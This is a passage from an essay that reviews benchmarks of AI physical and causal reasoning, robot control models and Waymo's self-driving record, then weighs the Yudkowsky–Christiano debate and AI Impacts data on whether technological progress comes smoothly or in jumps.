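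To find out what the models lacked, Ferrara gave them hints. On 124 of the pictures, Opus 5.5 was right about the deciding person 59% of the time without help and 65% of the time when a hint pointed to the deciding step. When the hint also set out the calculation for that step, with the necessary quantities but not the result, Opus 5.5 was right 91% of the time. Ferrara concludes that the strongest models can use the deciding quantity but don't produce it on their own.

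That is probably right, but the last hint reveals a lot, including speeds that a still picture can't show. Without hints, a model would have to work out those speeds from the stated rules about gravity, density and the strength of the push. Ferrara didn't measure how well the models could do this.

Ferrara also didn't test people, so although the benchmark shows that the models don't reliably calculate what will happen, it doesn't show that they are worse than people. Someone who glanced at the two seesaws would probably overlook a quarter of a square too, and people make mistakes even about the path of a pendulum bob after the string is cut. But the models were overconfident. The four Claude models that answered every question usually gave a probability of death of at least 80% or at most 20%, and these answers were right only about 60% of the time.

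### The order of events

*ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, June 2026) uses real videos of events such as a hairdryer blowing paper away. After seeing the start of a video, a model either picks the next frame from several candidates or puts shuffled later frames in order.

| | Next frame from three | Next frame from six | Order three frames | Order four frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
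| Guessing | 33% | 17% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 70.5% | 72% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 37.5% | 32.5% | 16% |
| Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 55% | 53% | 61% | 46.5% |
| InternVL-3.5 38B (open) | 29.5% | 17% | 28% | 5.5% |

Much of the fall in scores from three frames to four, which Zhu and colleagues call a "combinatorial collapse", comes from multiplying probabilities, as in the robot's 20-step coffee task. Ordering three frames takes three pairwise comparisons, while ordering four takes six. If the comparisons are independent, a model that scores 72% on three frames should score about 0.72², or 52%, on four. GPT-5.5 did worse than that. Seed 1.8 did better, scoring 46.5% where the same calculation gives 37%. Neither result suggests that models suddenly stop understanding events at four frames.

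For a hairdryer blowing on paper, models often chose a frame in which the paper was already far away over one in which it had just begun to flutter. They could apparently predict the outcome but not the steps leading to it. Zhu and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell how often people would make the same mistake.

GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.4 on all four tasks. But GPT-5.4 did worse at ordering than the older GPT-5.3, so progress from one version to the next is uneven.

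### What a right answer shows

A model can answer a question about a video correctly without using the video. Zhu and colleagues also asked ordinary questions about their videos, and GPT-5.4 answered 98% of them correctly with the videos and 95% without them. Gemini, another AI model, drafted the questions before human experts corrected them, so the wording may have revealed some of the answers. GPT-5.4 picked the correct next frame from three options only about half the time.

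*QuantiPhy* was designed to be harder to pass by guessing. Its questions give one property of an object in a video, such as the diameter of a pool ball, and ask for a number, such as the ball's speed. But in Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* (2026), the researchers say that models answered these questions reasonably well even without the video, and did "terribly" when the questions contradicted what the models had learned. In one test, the researchers told a model to assume that a car was 6,000 metres long and asked how wide it was. A car is usually about 40% as wide as it is long, so the answer is roughly 2,400 metres, but models tended to make up an answer.

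A robot could often manage in ordinary homes by knowing the usual sizes of things, but it would have trouble with unusual objects, such as a toy car or an oversized mug. One of the researchers told Stanford HAI that even the best models rarely beat chance at estimating distances and sizes. This is hard to interpret because "chance" has no obvious meaning for a numerical estimate and the account gives no human score.

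Another approach is to examine the model's explanation. In *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,062 questions about pictures and videos. Experts drew a causal graph of the objects, properties and events in each one. A second AI model then checked how much of the graph appeared in each explanation.

| Model | Correct answers | Objects, properties and events mentioned | Causal links mentioned |
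| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3 78B | 59% | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 68% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54% | 66% | 28% |

These models were already old when the paper appeared in June 2026. The low figures for causal links may also make the problem look worse than it is, since people leave out obvious steps when they explain something. The main comparison includes no human explanations to show how many steps people skip.

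In the same paper, Tang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B. When they trained it on the correct answers alone, its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 53% to 68%, but the share of causal links in its explanations fell from 21% to 9%, possibly because it had learned to write less. When they trained it on explanations that followed the graphs, accuracy reached 71% and the share of links rose to 26%. That version also improved from 58% to 62% on PhysBench without further training, so some of what it had learned carried over to other questions.

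In *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (October 2025), Bagdonaviciute and Vineet showed six models videos in which an object moves towards a goal, and asked whether it gets there. They also tested whether each model had noticed the object, the goal and any hidden obstacle, and whether it understood the motion and the layout. One would expect a model that passes these tests to do much better on the main question.

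GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it passed both physics checks (56%) than when it failed at least one (54%). It passed all five checks for only 21% of its correct answers. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet take this as evidence that models use shortcuts.

A simpler explanation for the weak link between passing the physics checks and answering the main question correctly is that many of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The main question has two possible answers, and the models got little more than half right. Understanding the scene wouldn't predict which guesses were lucky. The link was strongest for o1, the only one of the six models designed to reason before answering. It was right 60% of the time when it passed the physics checks and 49% when it didn't. The weak link may therefore not hold for current models with much higher scores.

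A model can also answer correctly because it saw the test questions or their answers in training, which is called contamination. Ferrara's program can generate new scenes whenever this becomes a concern. That is harder for tests built from videos on the open web, such as the one by Zhu and colleagues.

### What a wrong answer shows

Wrong answers can also mislead, because a model may reason correctly about a scene it has misread. Ferrara checked this by replacing the pictures with exact coordinates in text. Without hints, the three Claude 5.5 models were right about the deciding person 60–64% of the time with text and 57–59% with pictures. Misreading the pictures therefore explains little of their failure on these simple line drawings, though it may explain more with photographs.

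Failure to see what happened could explain more of the errors on Zhu and colleagues' test. They gave each model eight evenly spaced frames from a video lasting several seconds. A splash or a collision can begin and end between two frames, so a model may have had to guess how fast something was moving.

Models sometimes fail a question because they don't finish answering it, which is a real defect but not a false belief about physics. Ferrara limited the length of answers and counted any that ran over as wrong. One open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, scored below chance because 69% of its answers looped until they reached the limit.

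### Video generators

Researchers can't question a video generator directly, but they can measure how probable a video is under the model. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models that generate video by removing noise. They added the same noise to a real video and a reversed copy, then had the model estimate the noise in each. A larger error means the video is less probable under the model. If a model has learned how events unfold, its error should usually be larger for the reversed copy.

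People who watched both versions of 1,232 videos scored 79%. In about a fifth of cases they said they couldn't tell, which counted as half right. When they gave an answer, they were correct about 86% of the time. The best generator, LTX-Video-2B, scored 59%, and most of the others scored between 41% and 56%.

A model could tell that a video is reversed without understanding causes, for example by learning that cars rarely drive backwards. Xie and colleagues therefore compared each model's score on videos with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with its score on videos without one. The first score was 8.7 points higher for people and 5.9 points higher for the best generator, Wan2.1-14B.

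The generator Wan2.1-14B scored 55% on the causal videos and 49% on the others, while people scored 85% and 76%. The difference between the model's scores is two thirds of the human difference, but that measure is misleading because the model was nearly guessing on both kinds of video and so has little causal understanding.

Some results also suggest that the method measures more than knowledge of events. HunyuanVideo scored 26% on general scenes. A model with no sense of time's direction should score about 50%, so something made the reversed videos systematically easier for it to predict. But larger and newer models tended to score higher on the combined ranking, which agreed fairly well with people's opinions of which models generate the most plausible causes and effects. This is reasonable evidence of gradual improvement from a very low level, though only for open models, because the method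 needs access to a model's parameters.

A model's videos can also contradict its own text answers. In *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, which produces both text and video. In text, it correctly answered all 22 questions about bouncing balls, sliding cubes and pendulums, for instance calculating how high a ball would rebound. They then had it generate videos of the scenes from the same numbers.

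| Scene | Generated videos that matched the physics |
| --- | --- |
| Ball bounces | 1 of 24 |
| Pushed cube slides and stops | 2 of 40 |
| Pendulum swings | 0 of 32 |
| Cube slides down a slippery ramp | 0 of 24 |
| Cube stays on a rough ramp | 24 of 24 |

The perfect score in the last row is an accident, since the cube stayed put whatever the stated friction value. When Zollicoffer and colleagues instead described the outcome, writing that the cube slides down, it moved in six of eight videos.

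This supports Marcus's premise that skills don't automatically combine. The system can do the calculation, and its video half has access to what the text half computes from the prompt, yet the video doesn't reflect the result. However, the two halves have about 31 billion parameters each and share only 1.6 billion, so in some ways they are two models. Developers might be able to fix the problem by having the system write down its prediction before generating the video, since detailed descriptions of the correct motion made the cube slide more often in the experiments.

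### Causal questions in words

Language models have improved most on questions posed entirely in words. In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called the models "causal parrots" because they could repeat causal facts from their training text but not work out new ones.

Two tests from the same year, both by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, gave models less chance to rely on recall. CLadder tells a short story that includes some probabilities, sometimes using made-up words for the variables, and asks a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels. GPT-4 got about 62% right, or about 70% when a prompt led it through the steps.

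Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Suppose spills are correlated with full cups and with fast walking, but full cups and fast walking are uncorrelated with each other. If no hidden factors are involved, spills can't cause either one. Models in 2023 did little better than chance on the test. Training on the test's own examples improved their scores a lot, but much of the gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

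In 2025, Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found that reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, which reason before answering, did much better on Corr2Cause than earlier models had. The scores from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current systems. They are also weak evidence of the gap between models and people, since most people would find these questions hard without training.

A problem can still be hard when it is stated in words. Cosmos3-Super's 22 questions supplied every quantity and each needed one standard formula, so a model could answer them by recall, without understanding the physics. The text version of Ferrara's chain reactions also supplies exact measurements, but the model has to work out which of them matters. On this version, the Claude 5.5 models correctly identified the deciding person less than two thirds of the time.

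### Small changes

None of these benchmarks made the same small change for people and machines and compared the drops in their scores. Models vary widely in their sensitivity to changes. When Zhu and colleagues wrote questions that contradicted the video, GPT-5.4's score fell from 98% to 94%, while Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 94% to 49%. Models can also be too insensitive. In Ferrara's test, the Claude models that answered every question gave identical answers to both pictures in at least half of the pairs, although the right answers differed.

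Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison with people across different kinds of video.

| | General scenes | Physics experiments | Human actions | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 77% | 92% | 76% | 72% |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 37% | 77% | 66% | 37% |
| HunyuanVideo | 26% | 64% | 87% | 32% |

People's scores vary by 20 points, and the two generators' scores by about 41 and 61. HunyuanVideo beats people on human actions, perhaps because the web has many videos of them. It does badly elsewhere, which its average doesn't show, as one would expect from a collection of special cases. *IntPhys 2* gives similar evidence, since people stay almost perfect with moving cameras and shadows while most models fall to chance.

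### How large the gap is

Current models do best when a question supplies the relevant quantities in words. They are improving quickly, though unevenly, at following events over several steps. They do worst when they have to recognise or generate physically correct motion, but most tests of this don't include the newest commercial models.

| | Ability | Model and date of results | Score | Guessing | People |
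| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near human level or near perfect | Standard physics questions in words | Cosmos3-Super, September 2026 | 22 of 22 | – | Not tested |
| | Direction of time in videos of human actions | HunyuanVideo, 2026 | 87% | 50% | 76% |
| Improving | Chain reactions from a still picture | GPT-6.1 Sol, November 2026 | 75% | 50% | Not tested |
| | Choosing the next frame from six | GPT-5.5, June 2026 | 70.5% | 17% | Not reported |
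| | Ordering four frames | Seed 1.8, June 2026 | 46.5% | 4% | Not reported |
| Near chance | Direction of time in all videos | LTX-Video-2B, 2026 | 59% | 50% | 79% |
| | Spotting impossible events in complex scenes | Most models tested, August 2025 | About 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Mostly wrong | Generating bounces, slides and swings that match stated numbers | Cosmos3-Super, September 2026 | 3 of 120 | – | – |

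## Robots and self-driving cars

Robots and self-driving cars both have to act on their physical predictions. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers through busy cities, but robots still have trouble putting a plate in a dishwasher. The reasons for this difference are directly relevant to the disagreement between Alexander and Marcus.

### Two ways to build a robot policy

A robot policy is usually a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers take a vision-language model, add a component that outputs movements, and train the combination on demonstrations, which people often record by operating the robot remotely. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, such a policy handles instructions well but is weak on physics. The vision-language model learned to describe a mug in its original training, but the policy has to learn from the demonstrations alone what happens to the mug when the gripper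 closes.

A world-action model starts from a video-predicting model instead. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works in two steps. Asked to put a cup in the sink, it first generates a short video of the cup moving there. A second component, the inverse dynamics model, then computes the movements that would produce that video.

Robot models perform much better when they are first trained on video. Yu and colleagues trained the same design on ten simulated household tasks from three starting points. It succeeded 20% of the time starting from random weights and 68% starting from Wan2.2, a general video model. When Wan2.2 had first trained on another 14,600 hours of video, mostly of robots handling objects, success rose to 98%.

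However, the policy doesn't have to use its predicted video when it acts. A version in which the video and the movements couldn't influence each other scored 97%. Video prediction therefore seems to help mainly by shaping the network during training, which gives the network an implicit world model in Oh's sense.

NVIDIA says that a model trained on video already has a grasp of physics, so it needs fewer demonstrations. The videos from NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Super showed that this grasp is patchy. NVIDIA also trained two policies on the same robot data. The one that started from a model already trained on actions from several fields succeeded in 36.8% of simulated trials, compared with 28.1% for the other. NVIDIA credits the architecture, but the two starting points apparently differed in their training, so the improvement looks more like a benefit of broad data.

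### A narrow task on a real robot

Developers usually test robot policies in their own laboratories, and only a few times. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 trials per task and no margins of error. A robot that succeeds in 12 of 15 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, compares AI models in hundreds of trials on one type of robot arm. The arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, and the person supervising it doesn't know which model is in control. None of the four models in the May 2026 paper could do the task without extra training, so Arkhangelskiy trained each of them on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours' worth. People also operated the arm by remote control for comparison.

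| | Average time per item, counting a failure as four minutes | Speed relative to a remote operator | Items placed within 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote operator | 10.5 s | 100% | – |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 47% |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 51% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 44% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 165.8 s | 6.4% | – |

The top two models are too close to rank. Both had already trained on large collections of other robot data. ACT, in third place, is a much smaller model that learns a task almost entirely from demonstrations of that task. The earlier training gave the top two only a modest advantage over ACT on this task.

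Patel argued that today's hardware is good enough because people can do useful work with it by remote control. Figures from a *Show HN* post by vertix about PhAIL allow a rough check of this claim. The best model moved 64 items an hour, a person operating the same arm moved 330, and a person using their own hands moved over 1,300. The remote operator was therefore about five times faster than the model, and working by hand was about four times faster again. Patel is right that better software could achieve much more with this arm. But the arm and its remote controls also slow the work considerably, and a better learner would recover only part of the lost speed.

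PhAIL tests the models only on objects they trained on, so rare cases can't explain most of these failures. A model can train on many examples of picking up scissors and still fumble them. The models are also sensitive to changes that don't affect the physics of the task. Moving the bins and camera from the same side to opposite sides changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

### General models in control of robots

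GPT-6 Astra is a general model, but it is surprisingly good at controlling robots. Researchers have used language models in robotics since at least 2022, when Google's SayCan broke a request to clean up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag. SayCan left the movements to other software. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra can specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to. Users have had it stack blocks, slice cucumbers and paint the Golden Gate Bridge.

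In the simulated test RoboLab-120, Astra succeeded in 74.8% of trials without further training on robot data, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). The best specialised robot model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, though not in the same evaluation. Each of Astra's successes cost about $36 in computing fees. A simpler set-up cost about $2 per success and scored 66.3%, but it took nearly 19 seconds each time it chose its next movements, while specialised models respond in milliseconds.

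How Astra compares with specialised models seems to depend on the type of task. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which Astra briefly had the highest average. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that needed precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack, and the strongest specialised models did better on these. Astra might not have come first if the set had included a few more precision tasks.

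A test that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026 separates these abilities more clearly. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot while other software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, then was tested in scenes with new layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack. The models that put a box on a shelf pressed it between the robot's palms and never closed the fingers around it.

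The winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It was nearly perfect on four of the ten tasks (the warehouse, a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt). If it succeeded all ten times on each of those, it completed only 21 of the 60 attempts on the other six.

In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though the researchers had told them it was fragile. All nine could presumably have explained how to handle a fragile dish. Like ChatGPT's illegal queen move, this result supports Marcus's premise that separate skills don't automatically combine.

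Alexander can reply that the scores are rising quickly without any robot-specific breakthrough. GPT-6 Astra was released less than three months before the humanoid test and scored 46 out of 100 on it, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71. Anthropic reports that its models' combined score on a different set of robot tasks rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also found that a score depends as much on the robot's body and controls as on the model. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After the experimenters let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes. Failure with one set of controls is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks physical understanding.

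OpenAI has since merged its separate robotics team into its main research and product groups. It says that it began 2026 expecting to build robot control on video models such as Sora, then found that general models could control robots directly. The company was also under pressure to cut costs, so this finding may not have been the only reason for the merger. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University told reporters he thinks the merger means OpenAI no longer sees robots as a special problem. He still expects robots to need small specialised models that run on board without a network connection.

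### How much new data a new task needs

If skills overlap, robots should need less and less training for each new home, object or task. The best evidence for overlap comes from a 2025 study in which Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 on data from different numbers of places and tested them on household chores such as putting dishes in a sink. The version trained in about 100 places did roughly as well in unfamiliar homes as a model trained in those homes. This answers part of Patel's objection, because it suggests that developers don't have to visit every home. But the company ran the tests itself, and the model had training data for those chores. On a different task, in PhAIL, the same model needed hours of new demonstrations and still often failed.

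Robots now need less data to learn new tasks, if developers' reports are right. In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2026) report that a policy built on a video model needed a tenth as much data as standard vision-language-action models. The company mimic robotics is testing a successor, FLUX-mimic, with Audi. It says the new model can learn a factory task from as little as 30 minutes of robot data, depending on difficulty, while earlier methods needed 30 hours or more.

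| System | New robot data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four VLAs on PhAIL | About 13 hours for four kinds of object | Best is about 7 times slower than a remote operator |
| OpenWAM with two real arms | 1.5 to 1.7 hours per task | About 92% success at making toast, finishing a small Rubik's cube and sorting cups |
| FLUX-mimic | From 30 minutes per task | No success rate given |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulation | None | 74.8% success on RoboLab-120 |

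These figures suggest a fall, but they aren't directly comparable because the tasks, robots and standards of success differ. A company will naturally advertise the task that needed the least data. A new robot also requires further training. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* promises that training on video gives its model a head start on any new robot, but the model still has to be fine-tuned for that robot. NVIDIA says much the same about its models.

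None of these results compares how much work it takes to teach one model its first, tenth and hundredth kind of container. Developers may have found only a better starting point, with each new task still taking as much work as the last.

### What Waymo has achieved

A rough version of the container test exists for self-driving cars, with cities in place of containers. Google started its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. By early 2026, it was carrying passengers in ten metropolitan areas. Reaching the first area took eleven years, the next two took another four years, and the next seven took only about fifteen months.

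Each new city apparently needed less work than the last, as Alexander would expect if skills overlap. But Waymo also had far more money and cars by then, and regulators' decisions affect the pace of expansion. The ten areas rarely get snow, so the company may have added the easier cities first.

Waymo's safety record is good. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than would be expected of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, but that is still too few to measure deaths precisely, because American roads average about one death per 80 million miles.

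The remaining failures of self-driving cars are often strange. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted the pickup's path. People understand at once that a towed vehicle follows the tow truck, whichever way the towed vehicle points.

In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. The company updated its software, but Austin's school district reported more violations afterwards. This fits Marcus's claim that fixing particular failures can leave the cause in place. However, the problem is so specific that the first fix may just have been incomplete.

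During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars blocked streets while they waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of such junctions without difficulty. But they sometimes sent requests for confirmation, and so many arrived together that the replies came late. The long-tail calculation adds up rare situations as if they arrived one at a time, but a blackout puts a whole fleet in the same rare situation at once.

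### Why driving came first

Waymo has made progress both by covering special cases and by training general models. It maps each city in detail, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and lets them ask people for help. These measures reduce the number of situations a car has to understand by itself. Waymo also trains large networks on driving from many places and rehearses rare events in simulation, including in a version of Genie 3 it adapted for driving. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each part contributes, because Waymo hasn't published tests that remove the parts one at a time.

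Some of this would carry over to other machines that mainly have to avoid hitting things, such as delivery robots. It would carry over less well to kitchen work, which requires constant contact with objects. Wan and the counterfactual correction were also weak on contact. The humanoid test showed the same division, with perfect scores for walking between packages and almost none for picking up dishes.

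A car also has only a few controls, and it can usually stop when its software has low confidence. Stopping is not such a simple solution for a robot holding a full pan of hot oil.

Homes also contain unexpected physical details. Understanding Robots describes a walking robot that could handle nearly every floor until it reached a very rough carpet, so its makers bought a lot of carpets. Covering individual cases this way may well be enough for floors. On Epoch AI's five-stage scale for robot tasks, which runs from early research to commercial deployment, Waymo's taxis would be at or near the top, while loading laundry with a language model in control would be in one of the lowest two stages.

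### Whether robots lack data or ideas

Many roboticists think their field mainly lacks data. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, Ken Goldberg of Berkeley estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. The extra video used to train OpenWAM, a large collection by the standards of robotics, would take less than two years to watch nonstop.

Goldberg suggests using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work, much as Waymo's cars do. MIT professor Russ Tedrake says in unwire.hk's report that robotics companies have an advantage over AI laboratories because their robots are already gaining experience in factories and other workplaces.

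More demonstrations may not be enough. Skilled demonstrators show what they chose to do but rarely what would have happened if they had acted differently, which is the gap that the causal hierarchy theorem describes. Yu and colleagues generated these missing outcomes in simulation by rewinding to an earlier moment and trying other movements, such as stopping early or opening the gripper. This produced 32,000 short recordings, many of which showed failures.

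They then tested whether an inverse dynamics model, the component that turns predicted video into movements, could help with four new tasks without further training. They varied its training data and its inputs. One version received the instruction, the task history and the predicted video. The other received only the present scene and the predicted video, so it couldn't use the wording of a familiar task as a shortcut.

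| What the component sees | Trained on demonstrations only | Trained on demonstrations and alternative outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction, history, present scene and predicted video | 44.5% | 47% |
| Present scene and predicted video only | 44.5% | 94% |

Adding data to the old design raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and changing the design without adding data made no difference on average. Making both changes more than doubled the success rate. In the tasks that involved putting a pan on a stove, all the versions given only the scene and the video turned the stove on every time. Of these, the version trained only on demonstrations then got the pan onto the stove in 4 of 100 attempts, compared with 95 for the version also trained on alternative outcomes.

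Marcus can point out that the improvement needed a change of design, and Alexander can answer that the change was small and that the system still learned from examples, with no physics programmed in. The system also depended on a simulator that could return to exactly the same moment, which is impossible in a real kitchen, and each new task still needed demonstrations to train the part that predicts the video.

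## Forecasts, past jumps and the observations that would tell the views apart

Someone who wants to predict when robots will load dishwashers reliably can extend the current trend or allow for a sudden jump. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated the same choice for AI as a whole. Alexander summarises their debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

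### Should we expect progress to be smooth?

Christiano thinks valuable technologies improve smoothly because many people are trying to improve them. If a small change would make a product ten times better, someone has probably already made that change, and the improvements that remain take a lot of work. Weaker versions also earn money, so a company that can sell a robot for every kitchen could have sold a slightly worse one for most kitchens a little earlier. He expects jumps mainly in fields that few people work on. The Wright brothers could get ahead partly because the first aeroplanes weren't useful enough to attract a large industry.

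He predicts that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He puts the chance of a much more sudden change at about one in three.

Yudkowsky replies that a tiny change can have a huge effect when a process has a threshold, and gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose two reactors of nearly identical design each start with 1,000 neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before in the first reactor, and 1.001 times as large in the second, then after 10,000 generations the first has essentially none left and the second has about 22 million.

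He also denies that a technology has most of its power once most of the ideas behind it are in place. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, he says, yet it played far better than earlier programs. Christiano suspects that much of that leap came from spending, because a large team had taken over a problem that programmers used to work on alone. If so, a similar leap is less likely in robotics, where many companies already spend heavily.

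Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most about human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain's machinery but none of our technology, so Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can produce a very general ability. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for inventing things, whereas AI companies deliberately select for usefulness. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it noticed and set one up, but few companies make that mistake. He thinks the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight.

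Christiano's argument fits household robots fairly well, since whoever builds a good one will make a lot of money. It is weaker if nearly everyone is trying the same approach, because a thousand teams training similar models on more data could all miss an idea that requires a different kind of model.

Robots could also improve suddenly without a general solution. While hardly anyone buys them, data stay scarce. If they become useful enough to sell, they will collect data in people's homes, and the data will make them more useful. This would be a chain reaction of the kind Yudkowsky describes, but the robots could still be learning one case at a time.

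### How often technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the forecasting project AI Impacts, tried to measure how common jumps are. The researchers collected 38 historical trends, such as the span of the longest bridge, and measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. In their example, a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by two a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the new record is 95 years early.

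They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| | At least 10 years early | At least 100 years early | At least 100 years early and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

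Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last column, because some events affected more than one trend. On average, these jumps occurred at a rate of 0.001 per year per trend, or about a 1% chance per decade. The rate for an ordinary trend is probably lower, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Whether a trend had a large jump depended heavily on what it measured. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of those had a large jump. Six tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, and none of those did. This supports Christiano, who expects smooth progress in whatever people are trying to improve. But six trends is a very small sample, and even if 39% of all such trends had a large jump, about one in twenty samples of that size would contain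 none.

Progress was also smooth in the AI examples. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. Image recognition showed no such jump in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition, although there were only two earlier years of results for comparison. AlexNet still helped persuade the field to adopt neural networks, so a new approach can take over without a jump in scores. A general way of modelling the physical world might arrive in the same way.

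Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks for the causes of the ten largest clear jumps. Some happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight went about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards this record until they could fly far enough to cross. A forecaster tracking their range could have seen the jump coming. Similarly, a robot's score for loading dishwashers could leap when its grip becomes precise enough, even if it has learned nothing new about physics.

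Other jumps came from new physics. Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are a less extreme case. Physicists thought that none could work at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until a new family of materials broke that limit in the 1980s. One of them worked at over 90 degrees. According to AI Impacts, the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before that and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If researchers find a general mechanism for physical reasoning, progress may likewise be faster from then on, with or without an initial jump.

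Some jumps happened because someone wanted something nobody had wanted before. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubts that these base rates tell us much about AI. Someone in 1800 who learned that a bomb based on new physics would one day destroy a city couldn't have estimated its power from the history of ships and buildings. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he would start from the base rate and saw nothing about AI that should move him far from it. He said he might move if there were evidence that general intelligence is a different kind of thing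 from what neural networks do. Marcus and Alexander disagree about nearly the same question, so the base rate can't settle their disagreement.

### Scoring an old debate

Another way to choose between the views is to check whose earlier predictions came true. In 2023, one reader went through the roughly 700 pages of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and concluded that Hanson had probably done slightly better. The reader thought the result could range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how one weighs the topics.

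Yudkowsky expected clever methods to matter much more than computing power, and the past decade has been evidence against this. Hanson thought well of Cyc, whose developers typed in knowledge by hand, and that judgment has also turned out poorly.

Readers still disagreed about the most relevant prediction here, which was whether progress would come from a few big insights or many small ones. One cited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. Another replied that the main difference was more computing power, applied to a design based on one simple insight. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the record in a similar way in 2021, when Yudkowsky said that events had refuted Hanson and Christiano told him that Yudkowsky's own view had done badly over the same period.

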